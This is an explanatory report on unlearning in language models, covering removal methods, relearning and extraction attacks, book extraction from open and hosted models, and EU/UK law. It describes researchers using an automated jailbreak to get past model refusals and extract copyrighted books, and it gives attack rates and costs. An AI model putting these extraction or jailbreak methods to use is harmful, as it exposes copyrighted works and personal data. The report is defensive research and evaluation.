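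CIR takes out the shared part before computing the update. It collects a and g for all the texts to be forgotten, subtracts their averages, and finds the directions p in which they vary most. It then removes those directions:

a(specific) = a − Σᵢ (a · pᵢ) pᵢ

It does the same for g. The researchers removed 24 directions from a and 36 from g, assuming that whatever remains belongs to the particular fact.

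Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. They used Deeb and Roger's attack, training the model on some of the deleted facts for 100 passes and testing it on the others. CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best older method in biology, and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. CIR also did far less damage to the model, because they stopped it once error on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but let the older methods raise it by 3%.

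Those multiples are unstable because they divide by the older method's tiny effect. The abstract on the NeurIPS website gives 30 and 6 instead. The absolute scores are easier to interpret. With a simpler version of CIR that skips training on material the model should keep, accuracy after the attack was 51% in biology, about twice what guessing would give, and 41% in cybersecurity. The full method did better.

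The amount of general damage also predicted what an attacker could undo. In 50 runs with variants of CIR, fine-tuning reversed only the unlearning done after the model's error on the material it was meant to retain had risen by 0.1%. Sondej and Yang think this explains why Deeb and Roger, who allowed much more damage, recovered so much. If the pattern holds for other methods, a developer could use it to decide when to stop unlearning, but all 50 runs used the same model and the same set of questions.

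CIR takes 1 to 2 seconds per fact on a single GPU. Most of the effort goes into writing the list of facts. The researchers wrote three short sentences for each question, and they expect that covering all of biology and cybersecurity would take orders of magnitude more facts, written by experts. The sentences may also have to be in several languages. On a smaller Llama model, the update for the English sentence about Paris acted only 16% as strongly on the Russian version and 4% as strongly on the Portuguese one. Someone without access to the weights might therefore recover the fact by asking in another language.

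*RepSelect* (2026) applies the same idea to four models, some newer and some older. Measured after relearning, its reduction in the probability of the deleted answers was 4 to 50 times that of the best of five other methods.

### Making a fact slow to relearn

A developer can also leave the question of storage open and try to make retraining slow. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, start from a textbook result about gradient descent, which improves a model by repeatedly stepping down the slope of its error. Under simplifying assumptions, the distance between the weights after t steps and the best weights θ* obeys

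‖θ(t) − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ(0) − θ*‖²

The condition number κ compares how sharply the error curves in its most and least curved directions. If κ is 1,000, the formula guarantees only that the squared distance will fall to about 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps. This is the minimum progress an attacker will make, so training can still go quickly against earlier defenses that relied on making κ large.

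Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, therefore also flattens the slope. For harmful text, it estimates how much one small training step would lower the model's error L:

L(θ) − L(θ after one step) ≈ ρ‖∇L(θ)‖

where ρ is the size of the step and ∇L is the slope. BECON trains the model to make this gain as small as possible, so that the attacker's first steps achieve little.

A Zephyr-7B model that had unlearned biology with NPO scored 26% on WMDP. Fine-tuning it on 60 examples from the forget set raised its accuracy to 63%, close to what other studies report for the original Zephyr. With BECON added, accuracy after fine-tuning reached only 36%.

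Sixty examples is a very small attack, and longer attacks overcame the protection. In another test, the researchers trained a protected Llama-2-7B on harmful requests and replies. The share of harmful replies was 1% after 5 passes over the data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. Raising the learning rate fivefold increased the share from 1% to 34%. An attacker with the weights chooses both the number of passes and the learning rate. The protection also lowered the model's score on ARC, a test of science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

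### Leaving the material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering out text about dangerous biology for some of them. The filter checked each document against a list of terms, and a small classifier then evaluated those that contained at least two. More than 90% of documents didn't need the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version had no classifier and removed every document the list flagged, about 8% of those in the main training stage.

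The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models with safeguards added after training, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the added safeguards, but it didn't restore any of the filtered models' missing biology knowledge. Filtering had no visible effect on the models' unrelated abilities.

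Guessing also affects these scores less than it affects most WMDP results. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model scored each answer without seeing the other options, and the filtered models did about as well as chance.

If an unlearned model recovers a fact quickly, that is evidence that the fact was still stored. A filtered model, by contrast, has to learn the subject from the attacker's texts, so the 10,000 steps measure how long teaching takes. An attacker with good texts could train for longer. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect good texts to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

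O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. They also attacked models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. Those models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

### Putting a subject in a removable part

Filters miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, tolerates missed documents better than filtering does.

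The method reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training on text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved part. Text labelled as ordinary passes through the model with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

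Unlabelled documents on the subject to be removed do less harm than expected, because the model has already begun to use the reserved part for that subject. The researchers measured this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Filtering would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data for the model to learn from.

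The study's summary correctly says that the method takes seven times more fine-tuning to undo than RMU, but RMU is a weak comparison. The figure comes from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia with biology as the subject to remove. The table shows how much fine-tuning on biology each version needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
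|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

Selective Gradient Masking therefore withstood the attack about as well as filtering. Part of this resistance may come from the model being slightly worse in general. When the researchers compared it with a filtered model of equal general performance, the two relearned at similar rates in the later stages. Selective Gradient Masking preserves more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than strict filtering does. It needs 5% to 6% more training to reach the same general performance.

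GRAM, or Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, extends the idea to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module to each MLP for every sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged block is

h(out) = core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the module E is switched on and 0 if it is off. Virology text always trains the virology module. In the main experiment, it also trained the shared weights about half the time, which helps the model learn the subject but separates it less cleanly. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible models, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

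The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error, so a score of 1 means it predicts as well as the ordinary model. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM removed the subjects more thoroughly, scoring 0.60 on them against 0.85 for filtering. Even 0.60 is fairly high, probably because much of virology text is ordinary English. The study didn't test whether the models could answer questions about virology.

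GRAM also withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the attack used only about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would partly restore the knowledge, even in filtered models. The gap between models with and without a subject grew with model size, when measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues add in a blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

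GRAM protects a fact only if the attacker's copy of the model lacks the module. A developer can delete the module before publishing the weights. But if a company keeps the module for approved customers, anyone who steals the complete model gets the module too. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

### When the request comes after training

Filtering and removable modules require the developer to know before training what the model shouldn't learn. That is realistic for virology, but it doesn't help Leonor Vasquim if she asks a company to erase her birthplace from a finished model. A developer also couldn't reserve a module for everyone who might ask. Roland and colleagues tried at most 20 modules, for topics in children's stories.

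Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean suggests a way to delete knowledge after a model has been trained. The developer first unlearns the knowledge with an ordinary method, which may only suppress it, and then trains a new model with random weights to copy the unlearned one. The copy learns only from outputs, so it can't inherit knowledge that never shows in them. The copies relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Any knowledge that still shows in the unlearned model's output probabilities can pass to the copy, so the result depends on how well the first step suppresses it.

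Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly. They mixed its weights with random noise N:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

They then trained the damaged model to match the outputs it had given before the damage. The damage ranges from none at α = 0 to pure noise at α = 1. More noise slows relearning but makes the repair take more computing. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computing. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

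The method takes most of a training run, which is too expensive for removing a single fact such as one person's birthplace. But developers routinely train smaller, cheaper models to copy large ones, and unlearning a batch of facts first would add little to the cost. The detailed evidence comes from models with 100 million parameters, trained on text that was half Korean. The researchers report that the method also made unlearning harder to undo on WMDP.

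For deleting a single fact from a large, already trained model, the remaining options are methods like CIR, which take little compute but have been tested less thoroughly against attackers who retrain the model on the deleted facts themselves.

### Facts that the prompt supplies

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone else provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and put a passage containing the answer before each one. Models trained on filtered data answered these questions well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's hidden states on harmful text, stopped models from using the passages, and combining it with filtering protected better than either alone. All of the combinations failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

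O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could also read it without the model. The greater danger is what a capable model might do with the passage, such as explaining it or combining it with other sources, and filtering doesn't prevent that.

A model may also infer a missing fact from what remains. Articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology, so the stricter filter in the Wikipedia experiment removed them too, which reduced the model's knowledge of those subjects. Anthropic warns that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

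The two objections are not equally strong for personal data. Someone who can put Vasquim's birthplace in the prompt already knows it, but a model that was never trained on it may still infer it from related facts in its training data.

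## What the rates mean for open-weight and hosted models

A published recovery rate describes the risk to a deployed model only if attackers have the same access the researchers had. Most published rates come from laboratory tests on open models, without the filters and usage limits of a commercial service. The table shows which rates apply to each kind of deployment.

| Deployment | What the attacker can do | Rates that apply | Rates that don't |
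|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Read, retrain and compress the model, and ask it unlimited questions | All white-box and black-box rates, including 88% or more after relearning | Rates for models behind filters or other controls outside the weights |
| Hosted chat | Send prompts and read replies, within the host's limits | Rewording and repeated sampling, such as 29% on GPT-J | Attacks on hidden states or weights, and prompt searches steered by the true answer, unless the attacker can check guesses |
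| Hosted, with output probabilities | Also rank candidate answers | Ranking by answer text, which exposed most answers in 14 of 23 models | Attacks on hidden states or weights |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Also train the model on chosen examples | Relearning, as with the book passages from GPT-4o and Gemini | Resetting neurons or removing directions |
| Stolen weights | The same as with open weights, usually for one version | White-box rates without the original model, such as 45% for LUNAR | Comparisons between versions |
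| Insider access | Depends on the job, but may include old versions and the list of deletions | Comparisons between versions, which reconstructed up to 96% of deleted texts | Rates for attackers who must first find out what the developer deleted |

With open weights, the highest of these rates matters most, because one attacker can try every published method and keep whatever works. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights is in nearly the same position, since the filters that screen its replies run on the company's servers. An insider with access to the model from before the deletion doesn't need an attack if he knows what to ask.

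Relearning rates measured on downloaded models may be higher than what customers could achieve through a hosted fine-tuning service. The provider decides which training settings customers can change, and it can screen their training examples and the finished model's replies.

### Attempts that nobody sees

Someone who downloads a model can attack it offline for as long as they like. The developer can't see or stop the attempts, and can't recall the release when researchers publish a better attack. A published recovery rate comes from a fixed amount of effort with the methods available at the time. That rate, minus any successes due to guessing, is a lower limit on what people will eventually recover from open weights.

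A host can limit the number of questions, log them, filter the replies and replace the model. How much this helps depends on how many facts the attacker wants. Patil and colleagues' paraphrase attack samples 20 replies per fact, or 200,000 for 10,000 facts. The REBEL search tries up to 4,220 prompts per fact, or about 42 million for 10,000 facts. A host would probably notice traffic on that scale, but not somebody asking 20 questions about Leonor Vasquim, so usage limits protect a large collection of records better than they protect any one person in it.

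### Ten thousand deleted records

As an illustration, suppose a developer deletes 10,000 personal records from a model, and attackers recover them at the rates that Patil and colleagues measured for public facts in GPT-J:

- At 2.4%, the rate for the better logit-lens attack after the Max-Entropy defence, they recover 240 records.
- At 29%, the rate for rewording in the headline setting, they recover 2,900.
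- At 38%, the white-box rate in the same setting, they recover 3,800.

The first figure is misleading for open weights, because rewording would still recover about 2,800 records after the same defence.

All three figures allow 20 guesses per record. At the 38% rate, the attacker gets as many as 200,000 candidate answers, of which 3,800 are right, or about one in 53. The list is useful to somebody who can check answers automatically, for example by trying passwords, but much less useful to somebody who wants to publish people's birthplaces and can't tell which are correct. With a single guess per record, the white-box rate was 18%, which would give 1,800 correct answers in a list of 10,000.

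Real records would also vary far more than in this illustration. One person's address may appear hundreds of times in a model's training data and another's only once.

### Books inside open-weight models

Measurements on books show how large such differences can be. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. No developer had tried to delete the books, so the results show what a model can hold before any unlearning.

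The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and multiplied the probabilities of the other 50 to find how likely it was to continue with exactly those tokens. They counted the passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. Reaching that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which is very unlikely unless the model has memorised the text. They then moved ten characters further into the book and repeated the calculation. Coverage is the share of the book that falls within at least one extractable continuation.

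To check the threshold, the same procedure was run on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice had a probability below 10⁻¹³ percent. The method therefore almost never counts a chance match as memorised text.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had also memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. But it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection of nearly 200,000 books that the 200 came from. A developer who looked only at that average would have missed the near-complete memorisation of the two novels.

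Coverage also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. An attacker needs about two attempts on average to get a passage with a probability of 50%, and about 100 for one with a probability of 1%. The table gives coverage in percent at three minimum probabilities. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his books.

| Model and book | At least 50% (about 2 attempts) | At least 10% (about 10) | At least 1% (about 100) |
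|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 43.3 | 75.4 | 90.9 |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 4.4 | 15.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A host that allowed only a couple of attempts per passage would therefore roughly halve how much of *Harry Potter* an attacker could extract, compared with allowing 100. Someone with the weights has no such limit and may not need the extra attempts. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the novel and used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Commercial services generally don't let customers use beam search.

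That experiment is an extreme case, and Cooper and colleagues point out that there are easier ways to pirate a book. But it shows how little a later deletion could achieve for an open-weight model. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2025, and the researchers assume at least one million downloads in total. If Meta released a new version without *Harry Potter*, the copies already downloaded would still contain it.

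### Books drawn from hosted models

Hosting a model doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025, using only prompts and replies. They gave each model a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak that varied the wording of the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak.

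The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The share recovered counts only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The cost covers the requests to continue but not the jailbreak.

| Model | Share recovered | Longest passage, in words | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
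| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

The companies had trained their models not to recite books, and some also filtered the replies, but the text was still in the weights. The rates therefore measure how well those safeguards worked in 2025, and provide little evidence of how well unlearning would have worked.

The table also doesn't reliably show which model had memorised the most, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each service and mostly report the best run. They chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, but recovered no more than 10% in most of their experiments. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

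GPT-4.1's 4.0% reflects its refusals at least as much as what it had memorised. The model reproduced much of the first chapter and then refused to continue. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and repeated requests that the model had refused. That procedure also gave the model more of the original text, though, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The experiments also show that a host may not make much use of its advantages. The researchers often sent hundreds of requests in a row without meeting any safeguard. They told the companies about the problem on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, and the method still worked on some services at the end of that period. A host can patch its model, but the measured rate remains valid until it does.

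All four models have since been superseded, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer in Anthropic's chat application by the end of November 2025. The percentages shouldn't be applied to the models' successors. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments also used older models. A study of another extraction method, RECAP, did too, according to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*.

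### "Means reasonably likely to be used"

EU data protection law also takes account of what an attacker could realistically do. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national data protection authorities, sets out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model itself. To qualify, the likelihood of extracting somebody's data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of obtaining the data through queries. Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or another person.

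This does not test whether a company has met a particular erasure request, but an authority looking into Vasquim's request would face much the same problem of deciding whether anyone could still get her birthplace out of the model.

The EDPB lists factors that help to sort the published rates, including the attacker's costs and time, the available technology, and any additional information the attacker may have. Reading the hidden states of a downloaded model takes little money and no secret information, so it would probably count. A search steered by the true answer is less relevant, because most people who know the answer have no need to extract it. An attack that requires the original model would count if the developer had released that model publicly, but might not otherwise.

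The Board expects authorities to consider direct access to the model even when the developer has tried to keep personal data out of its replies. It notes that such measures may make the data harder to obtain by asking questions but no harder to extract directly. Authorities should also consider unintended disclosure, which seems to include theft. They may still apply different levels of testing to a public model, which unknown people can attack by unknown methods, and an internal model that only employees can use.

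Average recovery rates are a poor measure for this test, because the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. A rate of 2.4% could mean a small risk for everybody or near-certain exposure for 240 people in 10,000. The opinion sets no percentage below which a risk becomes insignificant. It also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The Max-Entropy defence is an example of this limitation.

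### Whether the weights contain a copy

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it. A novelist could therefore object to a model that contains her book, but Vasquim couldn't use copyright to have her birthplace removed.

Courts disagree about whether memorised text in a model's weights is a copy. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that memorising the lyrics in the model's parameters was a reproduction, as Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports. It was enough that simple questions, such as asking for a song's lyrics, produced recognisable versions, so GEMA didn't have to locate the text within the weights. OpenAI has appealed and argues that its models learn statistical relationships and don't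 store copies that users can simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026).

The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case against the music generator Suno, though that judgment isn't final either. It held that a work is reproduced if the model's parameters contain it in a form that technical means can make perceptible, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. GEMA had entered identical prompts between four and 176 times, depending on the song. Suno blamed the prompting for the similarities between its outputs and the songs, but the court considered the prompts simple and open-ended because they didn't specify melody or harmony.

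In both cases the court inferred what was in the weights from the model's output, so black-box evidence can be enough to prove that a model contains a work. It is less clear whether the court would find a copy if only a white-box attack could recover the text. The phrase about technical means might cover that situation, but the court also relied heavily on how simple the prompts were.

The injunction forbids Suno from storing the songs in its models, as well as from producing infringing music, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*. An output filter would not satisfy the ban on storage. Unlearning that only suppresses a song might not satisfy it either, if someone could still recover the song from the weights.

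The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI over its image generator. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, an infringing copy must at some point have contained or stored the work, and the judge found that this model had not. Getty received permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

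The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* adds that he would hold a provider responsible for its chatbot's infringing answers if the provider had not taken credible and effective measures against them. His opinion, which isn't binding, concerns articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, expect a ruling in the coming months.

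If a model's weights can be copies of books, developers of open-weight models face the greater legal risk, because every download might count as distributing those books. Cooper and colleagues note that US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. They see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but they oppose protecting every open model regardless of how its developer trained it.

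### Testing a hosted model from the outside

Some evidence supports judging a hosted model by black-box tests alone. Customers of a chat service can't reach its hidden states or weights, so white-box rates are a poor guide to what they could extract. White-box tests also leave out the filters customers would face. A regulator who required hosted models to withstand every white-box attack might reject services that leak hardly anything in use. The EDPB accepts that the appropriate level of testing depends on who can reach the model.

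That argument works only if black-box testers try as persistently as real attackers would, which the fixed scripts in WMDP++ did not allow. Testers should also attack the service as customers use it, with its filters on and the same compressed version of the model, and repeat the tests when the host changes either.

Even then, the result covers only the risk from customers, not how much a thief could recover from the weights or whether the company could safely publish them later. Black-box tests can support a claim that customers can't obtain a fact, but a company that claims to have deleted the fact needs to test the weights as well.

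Internal access can also improve the estimate of what customers might see. If a model has a 0.1% chance of completing a private passage when given its opening, a tester who samples 100 replies will miss the passage about 90% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. But if users type that opening a million times, the model will produce the passage about 1,000 times. Cooper and colleagues' method computes the probability of a specific wording after a specific prompt in a single run of the model, without sampling. A host can do this on its own servers without showing the weights or probabilities to outsiders.
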